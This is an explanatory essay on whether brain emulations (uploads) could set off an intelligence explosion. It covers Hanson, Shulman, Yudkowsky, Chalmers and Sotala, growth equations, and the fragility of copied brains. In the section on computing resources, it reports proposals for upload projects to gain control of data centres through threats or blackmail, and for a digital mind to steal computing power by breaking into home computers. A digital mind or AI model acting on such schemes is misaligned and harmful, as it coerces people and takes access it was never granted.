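# Brain Emulation as a Route to an Intelligence Explosion, and Whether Brains Are Too Fragile for It

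## What brain emulation and an intelligence explosion are

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. An upload is an emulation of a particular person, running as software. Nobody has made one. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth of intelligence in which each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

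Some writers expect uploads to set off such an explosion, since engineers can speed up, copy and edit software in ways they cannot with living tissue. Others accept that uploads are possible but doubt that they would cause an explosion. A third group thinks that a brain, which evolved to work under a narrow range of conditions, would break before anyone made it much smarter.

### From tissue to software

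Nerve cells, or neurons, carry the brain's signals. Each neuron receives pulses from others through a tree of fine branches, and when their total is high enough, it fires a pulse of its own down a longer fibre. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Throughout life, neurons and their connections change in ways that let the brain learn and keep its activity within bounds. These changes are called plasticity. A copy of the wiring without the rules for changing it could not form lasting memories.

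The standard plan for copying a brain is to scan it, build a model from the scan and run the model. The plan comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope, which destroys the original. A non-destructive scan looks unlikely because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, while water diffusing through living tissue limits MRI resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, more than a hundred times coarser. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, finds its synapses and estimates how the cell responds to its inputs. Finally, a computer steps the model forward in time, while a virtual or robotic body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

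The modelling step lacks data because electron microscopy shows the shape of a neuron but very little of the molecules that set how strong a synapse is or how easily a cell fires. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, therefore also want recordings from living brains, to tune a model and then test it. No one has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at the same time. Whole-brain models that reproduce some real behaviour or brain activity exist only for small animals such as the fruit fly.

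Brain emulation doesn't require a theory of thought. Sandberg and Bostrom are betting that engineers could reproduce intelligence without understanding it, given a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the job to porting a program to a new computer, which requires knowing the programming language but not how the program works. This is also a reason to think that emulation might arrive abruptly. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a 2014 book by Bostrom, likened it to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's store of technology, where years of progress yield nothing until the lock opens and everything inside becomes available at once.

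Brain emulation requires some level of detail below which the particulars don't matter, just as someone who only wants to know which logical operations a computer chip performs can ignore the exact currents in it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. They contrast it with turbulence in a fluid, where nobody can predict the large swirls without also modelling the small ones, and they grant that emulation is infeasible if brains are like this. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the right level lay somewhere between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also tracks neurotransmitters and other small molecules inside each part of the cell.

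Unlike a simulation, which only matches what a system does, an emulation also reproduces how the system does it. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on someone's diary. The program learns the diarist's style and opinions and writes convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either recall the memory or fail to. A diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. Even a recording of the person's whole life would not contain enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such a recording would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths spread over some 10²² possible connections.

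Imitations of this kind tend to work in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones, and an upload meant to push science past its human limits would mostly face unfamiliar ones. That is why the debate is about emulations. An emulation can still be bad, since a model may have the right kind of workings but the wrong numbers, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as something to measure separately.

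### Good's argument, and where an upload fits

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he had described the mechanism as early as 1959. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, though that would fall short of copying a person.

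The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument on three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as the average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. The amplification premise is that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allows centuries for equivalence and decades for each later step. He also sets aside what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

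Brain emulation supports the equivalence premise. The brain is a machine, Chalmers reasons, in the sense that it consists of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways. People will one day be able to emulate that machine. The emulation would behave roughly as a human does, and so would count as AI. (On this usage an upload is a kind of AI.)

Critics have objected to every step of the argument. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system might duplicate a person's behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers replies that behaviour is enough for this argument, since a system that does brilliant work will change the world whether or not it has an inner life. Roger Penrose argued that thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can follow. Chalmers answers that engineers might then build a machine that uses those processes. The argument would fail, however, if a nonphysical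 mind influenced the brain in ways no machine could imitate. Chalmers finds little evidence for such a mind, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

The extension premise requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it does not produce smarter children. Emulation has the same problem, because even a perfect copy of a person is only as intelligent as that person. An upload would therefore establish equivalence but leave extension open. To get greater intelligence, Chalmers suggests, people might run emulations on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify them, or study them until they understood cognition well enough to build something better.

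Amplification could also fail, both for uploads and for every other kind of AI. The argument for it works by induction. If each generation can build a successor that is more intelligent by a fixed margin, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that the thesis may be false. A 10 percent improvement might allow only a 5 percent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 percent above its starting point instead of exploding.

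### Faster, more numerous or better

A speed gain makes a mind think faster without changing how it thinks. A gain in numbers means more copies of a mind working at the same time. A quality gain produces a mind that can solve problems the original could not solve at any speed.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. He argued that a dog whose mind ran very fast would not reach a human insight even after a thousand years of experience, though it might if its mind were rewired first. He called mere fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and thought that most speculation about superintelligence had imagined nothing stronger.

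Increases in speed might still compound. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, which assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. If the designers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would end the doubling at some point, and Yudkowsky has since disowned the estimate. It also assumes that only thinking time limits how fast new chips can be developed, but factories and experiments take time too.

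Uploads could be added more easily than people because a copy needs no childhood or training. Their population could grow as fast as factories made the hardware and investors paid for it. But copies think alike, and Hanson expected large families of copies to do worse in trades that reward creativity, which presumably include research.

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind may prove less than it seems to, because humans, unlike dogs, study how minds are designed. A good neuroscientist with a thousand years to work might well discover how to make neuroscientists smarter, in which case faster thinking would have led to better thinking.

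### Three claims about fragility

Fragility here means a brain's tendency to fail when someone copies it with errors, alters it, or runs it outside its normal conditions. A brain could be fragile in any one of these ways but not the other two, and each kind of fragility would block a different part of the route from brain emulation to an intelligence explosion.

Fragility in copying means that small errors in the scan or the model would add up to a broken mind. Hanson thought most early attempts, or "proto-uploads", would go crazy or attempt suicide because their makers would get some important detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion. If nobody ever got past that stage, there would be no working uploads, and only biological people would be left to improve.

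Fragility under alteration means that a good copy of a brain stops working properly once someone changes its design. Hanson remarked that evolution has mostly left the brain's old systems alone and wrapped new ones around them, which is consistent with the old systems tolerating change poorly. Uploads that nobody could safely alter might still be fast and numerous, but they would have no direct way to achieve a quality gain.

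Fragility in operation means that a mind would fail if it ran much faster or longer than a human brain does, or were much larger. Vinge guessed that a mind a million times faster than its keepers would probably burn out within a few weeks of the keepers' time. One such week would hold about 19,000 years of thought, so this limit is fairly loose. Hanson suggested a tighter one, that uploads might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. He saw a partial remedy in saving a backup while the upload is still young and restarting from it.

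### How the idea developed

In 1929, the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined that people would replace their brain cells with synthetic parts. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the first careful technical analysis to Ralph Merkle, who wrote in 1989 that a complete map of the human brain's cellular wiring was "only a few decades away".

Vinge's 1993 essay brought the intelligence explosion to a wide readership. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: AI, computer networks, close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Uploading was not on the list, but he thought it would be easier to build up from human minds than to create AI from nothing, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans.

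A year later Hanson described a future centred on uploads. He supposed that AI would prove so hard that people would learn to copy brains before they learned to design minds. He argued that copies would then flood the labour market, wages would fall and total wealth would rise. Uploads would remain much the same sort of people, with the same motives and abilities. In his account the upload era ends when human-level AI becomes cheap enough to compete or when people understand brains well enough to redesign them, so an explosion in the quality of minds would come after the period he described.

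In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom turned from the consequences of brain emulation to its engineering. They ranked levels of success from a list of the brain's parts, through an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning, to one that is recognisably a particular individual. They also named a level at which an emulation can hold a human job, but set it aside as hard to define. That level matters most for an intelligence explosion, where the job would be a researcher's.

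This work has led to four positions. Some writers hold that speed and numbers are enough, because a large population of fast researchers would find whatever improvements are possible. Others, including Hanson, expect uploads to transform the economy without any runaway improvement in the minds themselves. A third group wants to raise the quality of minds directly, either by modifying uploads or by human intelligence amplification, which means making biological people smarter with genetic changes, drugs or electronics. A fourth group argues that brains are too fragile for anyone to improve them very far by altering them.

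They disagree about factual questions that experiments could in principle settle, including how faithfully anyone can copy a brain and how much change a working brain tolerates. It is also unclear whether a fast or improved upload would stay sane, and whether it would avoid value drift, a gradual change in what a mind wants that it has not chosen and perhaps not noticed. Timing is another issue, since Hanson's scenario depended on uploads coming before AI, and AI is now far ahead.

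## The case that fast, copied minds would start an explosion

People who think speed and numbers are enough to start an intelligence explosion begin by comparing the cost of computers with wages. Once a computer can run a copy of a good engineer for less than the engineer's salary, a project that improves emulation software can staff itself with copies of its best people. Its progress then depends on how many computers it has rather than how many experts it can hire. Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argued that this could set off an intelligence explosion. (A hard takeoff is one that leaves people no time to react.) He was responding to Hanson, who had described how a company might bring the first uploads to market and expected a less abrupt change.

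### From a cheap engineer to a large workforce

Shulman accepts most of Hanson's account of the early stages. In that account, a billion-dollar project employs thousands of scientists and engineers of mixed ability. Their first working emulation uses a great deal of computing, so they try shortcuts in the model, checking after each one that the emulated person is still sane. Hanson expected the early shortcuts to cut the computing needed by several factors of ten and later ones to be much harder to find. Eventually an emulation costs less to run than a human professional costs to hire, and the project starts selling emulations' labour.

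Shulman thinks the project would do better to use them to improve its software further. That work requires people who know the software's particular design, which takes outsiders a long time to learn. The project's own engineers already know it, so the project can scan one of them and run as many copies as it has computers for. If a copy lacks some skill, the project can speed it up while it studies. At a hundred times human speed, four years of study would take about two weeks, and every copy made from it afterward would already have the training.

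The new workforce would be better as well as larger, since the project would copy only its best people. Hanson points out that copies think alike, which counts against this, though a project could scan a few dozen engineers instead of one.

An explosion also depends on whether more research would still produce improvements. Shulman reasons that the few thousand people who bring the cost of an upload down to the level of a salary must still be making good progress when they get there, so a workforce many times larger should achieve far more, even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. This holds if better software brings the cost down. But if the project mostly waits for cheaper chips, the cost could fall below a salary long after the easy software improvements have run out, and millions of engineers might find little left to do.

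### Where the computers would come from

A project backed by a national government could take over a large share of the country's data centres, which Shulman thinks would be enough to run many millions of copies at human speed. Getting the cost of a copy just below a human salary would not by itself make this possible. If the computing for one copy cost $200,000 a year, a million copies would cost $200 billion a year. Running many millions would require either an enormous stock of computers or software that was already much cheaper to run than the break-even point.

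Shulman thinks a private project would probably not stay private, because any state that learned of the technology would seize it on national security grounds. If a firm escaped this, it could raise money by having its uploads write books, music and computer games at great speed, which an existing company could sell online without revealing who had made them. Shulman also suggests phone sex lines, which would earn money without the uploads' software leaving the building. The firm could also anonymously contact a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control data centres, and prove its success by producing a complex piece of writing moments after they asked for it. It could then win them over with promises, arguments, threats or blackmail.

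These plans are outdated because language models now write long texts in seconds. Fast writing would no longer prove anything, and uploads would have to compete with those models for customers.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) also considers a digital mind that steals computing power by breaking into home computers. It might run 12,000 copies of itself on them, assuming the computers are a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and the mind needs 10¹³ operations per second. For an upload, Sotala quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. Even at the low end, the whole stolen network would supply only about an eighth of the computing power one upload needs.

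The first upload might still have far more computing power available than it needs. Sotala describes this situation, known as a hardware overhang, which can occur when the software for a mind takes longer to develop than the computers to run it. Brain emulation looks like a good candidate for an overhang because it mainly lacks data about brains at present. An overhang would help everyone with computers, though, and Hanson replied to Shulman that rivals with money could invest in the same research.

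### The growth equation

Shulman puts the feedback into an equation. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, which he measures as the total researcher-years of work on emulation design so far. Let *h* be the amount of hardware, and let *e* be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then has *h* times *e* researchers, each of whom adds one researcher-year every year:

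ds/dt = h·e(s)

Here *e* depends on *s* because research makes uploads cheaper to run. Shulman treats *h* as fixed in the short run. The result depends on how steeply *e* rises as knowledge accumulates.

He gives no formula for *e*, but a simple one to try is e = c·s^a, where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* represents the returns to research, meaning how much improvement each additional unit of research yields. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies the number of uploads a computer can run by about 1.4 if *a* is 0.5, by 2 if *a* is 1, and by about 2.8 if *a* is 1.5.

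Each doubling of *s* then takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before, because it requires twice as much research and the workforce doing it is 2^a times as large. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take the following times.

| Exponent a | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.41 years | 2 years | 2.83 years | no limit |
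| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 0.71 years | 0.5 years | 0.35 years | about 3.4 years |

In the last row, *s* becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. In reality, some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the minimum hardware needed to run a person, would stop the growth before then. The last row still describes an intelligence explosion in Shulman's sense, while the first row describes research that keeps advancing but never leads to one.

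Steady doubling requires *a* to be exactly 1, so Shulman is right that it would be something of a coincidence. But he also claims that the outcome depends on hardware. If a project with a given amount of hardware would grow steadily, he writes, one with much less would slow to a crawl, and one with ten times as much would see "an immediate explosion".

With a power law this is wrong, unless "explosion" just means fast growth. If *a* is 0.5 and the project gets ten times the hardware, the first doubling takes about five weeks instead of a year, but the next takes seven weeks and the one after that ten, each still 41 percent longer than the last. After a little over two years, knowledge has grown a hundredfold and a doubling takes a full year again. The same growth would have taken nearly 22 years on the original hardware, but the project has not crossed from one kind of growth to the other.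 As long as *h* is constant, this is true whatever the shape of *e*, because *h* multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, so ten times the hardware produces the same sequence of events ten times faster.

Shulman expected a tipping point because he thought that on a small hardware base each software improvement adds only a few researchers, and diminishing returns may cancel out their contribution. But a 10 percent improvement adds 10 percent to the workforce whether the project has a thousand researchers or ten million, and that percentage, not the number of researchers added, determines whether the next doubling will be shorter.

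His claim is stronger if the returns get steeper as research goes on. Engineers might progress slowly while they find shortcuts one at a time, then much faster once they understand which details of a brain matter. Suppose *a* is 0.5 until knowledge has grown 64-fold and 1.5 from then on. A project whose first doubling took a year would need 17 years to reach the steep part of the curve, and the runaway growth would take another 19. With ten times the hardware, the two stages would take 20 months and 23 months. Progress on the smaller project would slow for 17 years before it began to speed up, while the larger project would produce an explosion within four years. Hanson's guess about shortcuts implies the opposite pattern, with easy gains first and hard ones later, so more hardware would give a quicker burst followed by an earlier slowdown.

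The doublings could also get shorter if hardware grew along with knowledge. If a project spent its uploads' earnings on computers, so that *h* rose in proportion to s^0.6, an *a* of 0.5 would behave like an *a* of 1.1. So Shulman's ideas for making money may matter more to his conclusion than his one-off tenfold increase does.

Another weakness is that the equation treats a million people working for a year as equal to one person working for a million years. Yudkowsky (2008) disputed this in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, saying that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Some steps in research have to wait for others. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show how much this can matter. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* processors, the whole job runs 1/((1−f) + f/n) times faster. If a tenth of the work in research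 has to happen in sequence, then under this law no number of copies could speed it up more than tenfold.

A project could avoid part of this problem by using its hardware to run fewer copies at higher speed. This would work well for emulation research, because many of its experiments consist of changing a program and running it, and they would speed up along with the researchers.

### The speed explosion

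An older argument gets its feedback from better chips instead of better software. *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), imagines machines that can do the work of computer scientists. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that this rate is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial together. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years. Cheaper computing then makes it possible to run more artificial scientists, which shortens the halving time again.

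Solomonoff wrote this as two equations. Let *c* be the size of the whole research community, starting at 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. *R* is annual spending on artificial scientists, in units of what it would cost at the starting price to match the human community:

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The constant *A* is 0.1733, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. With any positive spending, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. If annual spending is enough to match a tenth of the human community at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to under five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to a little over 21. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore moves the date by only about 17 years.

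Yudkowsky's version differs from Solomonoff's in that the scientists become faster, not just more numerous. Yudkowsky described a sequence of ever-quicker doublings for AI in general in 1996 and reworked it for uploads in 2008. He supposed that chip engineers, and the whole economy around them, run as software on the chips their own factories make. If computing speed doubles with every eighteen months the engineers experience, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years.

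Yudkowsky mainly wanted to distinguish this from the weaker feedback that already exists, since chip designers have long used computers. He asked how much sooner the next generation of chips would arrive if human designers had much more advanced computers but none of the knowledge that went into making them, and guessed that it would take seventeen months instead of eighteen. If uploaded designers ran on hardware six doublings ahead, the whole industry would run 64 times faster, because the designers themselves would. A commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design without powerful computers. That is a fair point about human designers, but it doesn't weaken the argument about uploads.

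The same reasoning applies when research gets stuck. If chip makers needed ten years of work to get past an obstacle, uploads of them running at a hundred times human speed would still experience ten years of work, but about five weeks would pass in the outside world.

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both assume that each researcher-year improves computing by the same percentage, however much research came before. In Shulman's notation, this makes *e* grow exponentially with *s*, which is eventually steeper than any power of *s*. A curve like this would support Shulman's claim about hardware. The evidence for the assumption is Moore's law, the long, regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, the record of past doublings fits equally well whether progress depends on the calendar or on how much thinking researchers do. He prefers the second reading because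 of what is known about how progress happens. Testing that reading would require comparing progress with the research effort that went into it.

Neither Solomonoff nor Yudkowsky took the infinity literally. Solomonoff took it as a sign that the equations break down near that point. The steady fall in cost had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more of them was a matter of faith based on past performance. His more modest estimate was a research community at least a hundred times larger within 11 years. Yudkowsky said his own scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". It requires robots whose hands and sensors speed up as fast as the chips do. If they lag behind, their rate of improvement limits growth. He also thought somebody would try to make the uploads smarter well before the process finished.

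Chalmers concedes that the doublings cannot go on forever under relativity and quantum mechanics, or simply with a finite supply of energy, but he says human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. Sotala cites a physicist's estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That would be enough to run 10¹⁵ uploads, even if each needed the computing power at the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

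### What the case requires of the brain

Sotala lists many advantages a digital mind might have over a human one, most of which depend on changing how the mind works. Engineers might remove its biases, or enlarge its working memory so it could follow more trains of thought at once. They might add new mental modules, such as a region that perceives structure in computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. Minds might also exchange thoughts directly, or pass each other skills as self-contained parts. Sotala warns that these advantages shrink if minds are hard to understand and modify, and expects uploads to be harder to modify than AI designed for the purpose.

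Speed and copying require no such changes. A mind that runs 10 percent faster than a human gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Copying saves even more time, because a human worker takes two or three decades to raise and train. It also avoids the expense of raising a child, which in the United States is between $216,000 and $252,000 for the first 18 years, by the estimate Sotala used.

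Copying can also substitute for some of the alterations. A project can train one upload and copy the whole person instead of moving a skill from one mind to another. It can also save an upload while it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved version, instead of editing out fatigue. Sotala credits this idea to Shulman. Restarting would suit tasks that take a day better than research that takes years, since each restart also erases what the upload has learned since the save.

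Copies might also cooperate unusually well. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among uploads would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An upload might accept being deleted as long as other copies of it carried on. Such a group would waste less effort on internal conflict than a company or university does. But this would depend on the person copied, and Sotala notes that uploads may cooperate no better than people do now. A large population of them could then spend its time competing for hardware.

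The argument from speed and copying doesn't require redesigning a brain, so it isn't undermined if brains break when altered. Even if the first attempt to improve a brain made it fail, a project could still run a million unaltered copies at high speed.

Fragility in copying matters even after the first upload. Shulman's *e* rises when engineers find a way to run the same person with less computation, which usually means leaving out some detail of the brain. Each shortcut therefore risks damaging the copy. Sotala cites estimates of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ operations per second for running a mind, far below the 10¹⁸ at the bottom of the range for uploads. If engineers could cut an upload's requirement from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁴, each computer could run ten thousand times as many uploads. But engineers working on an upload have to preserve the person, while the designers of an AI may use any method that works.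 The less detail a brain can lose before it stops working, the sooner *e* stops rising. Fragility in operation also threatens the argument, which assumes that uploads would stay sane through very long stretches of experience at high speed.

Even if all of this worked, no single upload would be more intelligent than the engineer it came from. Shulman's equation describes growth in the amount of research. Any gain in intelligence would have to come from what the researchers discovered, which need not involve the brain. Chalmers expects that if emulation came first, it would greatly help the search for a method that can be extended to produce greater intelligence, such as a learning algorithm. The first mind to surpass human intelligence might then be an AI that uploads had designed without basing it on a copied brain.

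## The case that uploads would bring growth without runaway improvement

Hanson agrees with Shulman that cheap uploads would work in huge numbers and at high speed, but he doesn't expect their minds to improve much. He thinks nobody would know how to rebuild an upload into something smarter, so most of the growth would come from making more copies.

Hanson described the arrival of uploads in "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), a 2008 essay reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he works out what kind of society would follow. "Em" is his word for an upload.

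### A brain that nobody can redesign

In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson compared an upload to "a big opaque black box". Its owners can run it, copy it or change its speed, but they can't take out its musical part and use that alone, or merge two copies whose experiences have diverged. His book allows for a limited set of useful tweaks, perhaps a thousand by the time uploads compete for most jobs, but no reorganisation of the mind.

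Yudkowsky thought this was inconsistent with the large efficiency gains that Hanson also expected. He argued that if engineers could make an upload a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane, they would know enough to make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so the early gains would come from removing the excess.

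Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain vary by a factor of ten million, depending on the level of detail. A coarser model would need less computing, and engineers could test by trial and error whether it still behaves like the same person, without knowing how that person thinks. But these savings end once the model contains nothing superfluous, and further gains in efficiency would require the kind of understanding of the brain that Yudkowsky had in mind.

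Hanson thinks the first outcome is more likely, mostly because of his own experience. He spent nine years researching AI and other software at Lockheed and NASA, and came to expect that minds would be very hard to redesign. He argues that even a full view of the brain's circuits might not help much, because programmers often learn little from reading someone else's tangled code. However, he told his 2012 audience that he was describing an early era and that more might become possible later. The black box is a simplifying assumption that lets him apply ordinary economics to uploads, and it gives no reason to think that minds would stay the same forever.

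### An economy that builds its own workers

Factories can make machines quickly, but the supply of workers can't be expanded as fast, and this limits growth. In a standard textbook model where machines and buildings earn a third of all income, doubling them without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent. If factories could make workers too, doubling both would double output, which could be reinvested to double them again. The economy could keep growing at a steady rate even if nobody invented anything.

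The speed of uploads matters less to this growth than it might seem. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an upload rises in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. On that assumption, the same hardware does about as much work running one upload at a thousand times human speed as it does running a thousand uploads at human speed.

Hanson expects the upload economy to double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly on history. By his figures, quoted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. Another 280-fold jump would cut the doubling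 time to 20 days, and another 60-fold jump would cut it to three months.

Two past jumps are weak evidence that a third will happen, or of how large it would be. The factory estimate is more persuasive because it describes a mechanism. But it holds only if mines, power stations and chip plants can all expand at the same pace, since the slowest would hold back the rest.

At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson expects the era to last a year or two. Wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an upload's hardware, because anyone could copy another worker as long as the work paid more than that. Biological people could no longer live on wages, but those who owned land or shares would get rich, since their investments would grow with the economy. Innovation would account for a smaller share of growth than it does now, because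 hardware and copies would contribute so much more.

### Many projects with small leads

Shulman's scenario depends on one project pulling far ahead of the others. In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson gives several reasons to think this wouldn't happen.

A project with a 1 percent chance of producing cheap uploads might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but Hanson thinks nobody could persuade investors to put up that much. Once an attempt costs less than a billion, he expects dozens of groups to try. Most would go bankrupt within a decade, and others would learn from their failures. The first success, even an expensive one, would attract a lot of investment. Hanson can't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so competitors would already be using similar methods, and he doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

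The leader would also want to start selling uploads as soon as they cost less than human workers, even if this leaked some of its methods. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept them, which would give rivals time to catch up. Hanson grants that the winner might make trillions of dollars, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he thinks this would fall short of taking over the world.

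Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed. Hanson concludes that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one team with a head start. Engelbart is a weak precedent for uploads, though, because his tools didn't do any of the thinking, while uploads could work as engineers themselves.

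Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months, and that copies of a few carefully chosen people would have the same aims. Hanson expected profit-seeking firms to choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty, and pointed out that even twins fight.

A one-year lead could also be worth more than Hanson suggests. Suppose running an upload at human speed costs $200,000 a year. If cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, a hundred engineers running a thousand times faster would cost $20 billion a year, which a government or a very large company could afford. By the time a rival caught up, those engineers would have had the equivalent of a thousand years to work. How much they could accomplish depends on the returns to research.

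### Do more researchers mean more progress?

Hanson thinks the returns to adding researchers diminish quickly. He says that in economists' measurements, progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it. On that pattern, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it ten times as fast. He adds that most innovation happens outside formal research, and that countries spending more on research don't grow noticeably faster. He grants that studies disagree, but thinks they allow for a modest effect at most.

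He has used this argument against people who expect uploads to create superintelligent AI almost immediately. Their calculation starts with a million uploads of top researchers, each a hundred times as productive as an average researcher and running a million times faster than a human. If these uploads replaced a field of a thousand average researchers, the work would go a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

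Taking the square root of a hundred billion to allow for diminishing returns doesn't help Hanson much, because the result is still about 316,000, enough to fit three centuries into a little over eight hours. Even that discount is probably too large, since returns diminish partly because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, which one very fast researcher wouldn't do. Hanson's better objection is the cost of hardware. A million uploads at a million times human speed would need as much hardware as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could run them.

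Hanson expects human-level AI to arrive after uploads. He thought ordinary AI research would take two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. In three centuries, the economy would double twenty times at today's growth rate. If uploads arrived when AI was halfway there, ten doublings would remain, and an upload economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. AI has since progressed far faster than he assumed. Even on his figures, growth without runaway improvement would last less than a year for people outside the upload economy, though for the fastest uploads it would last a thousand years or more.

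The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses an equation that separates two kinds of diminishing returns. It comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

For uploads, *A* can stand for the number that a unit of hardware can run, and *L* for the number of researchers. The constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers get in each other's way. Hanson's square root corresponds to a λ of 0.5. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size needs twice as long for each doubling of *A* as for the last.

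When the researchers are uploads, this becomes Shulman's growth equation, except that adding researchers also has diminishing returns. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ but makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With Hanson's λ of 0.5, an explosion on fixed hardware requires each doubling to be less than about 1.4 times as hard as the one before.

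If ideas get harder to find more quickly than that, progress can still continue as long as hardware keeps growing. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, efficiency eventually grows as fast as the hardware, so if factories doubled the hardware every month, the efficiency of uploads would eventually double every month too. That is fast, steady growth of the sort Hanson predicts, and research continues to improve efficiency throughout. But nobody knows the value of β for emulation software, because nobody has a working emulation to improve.

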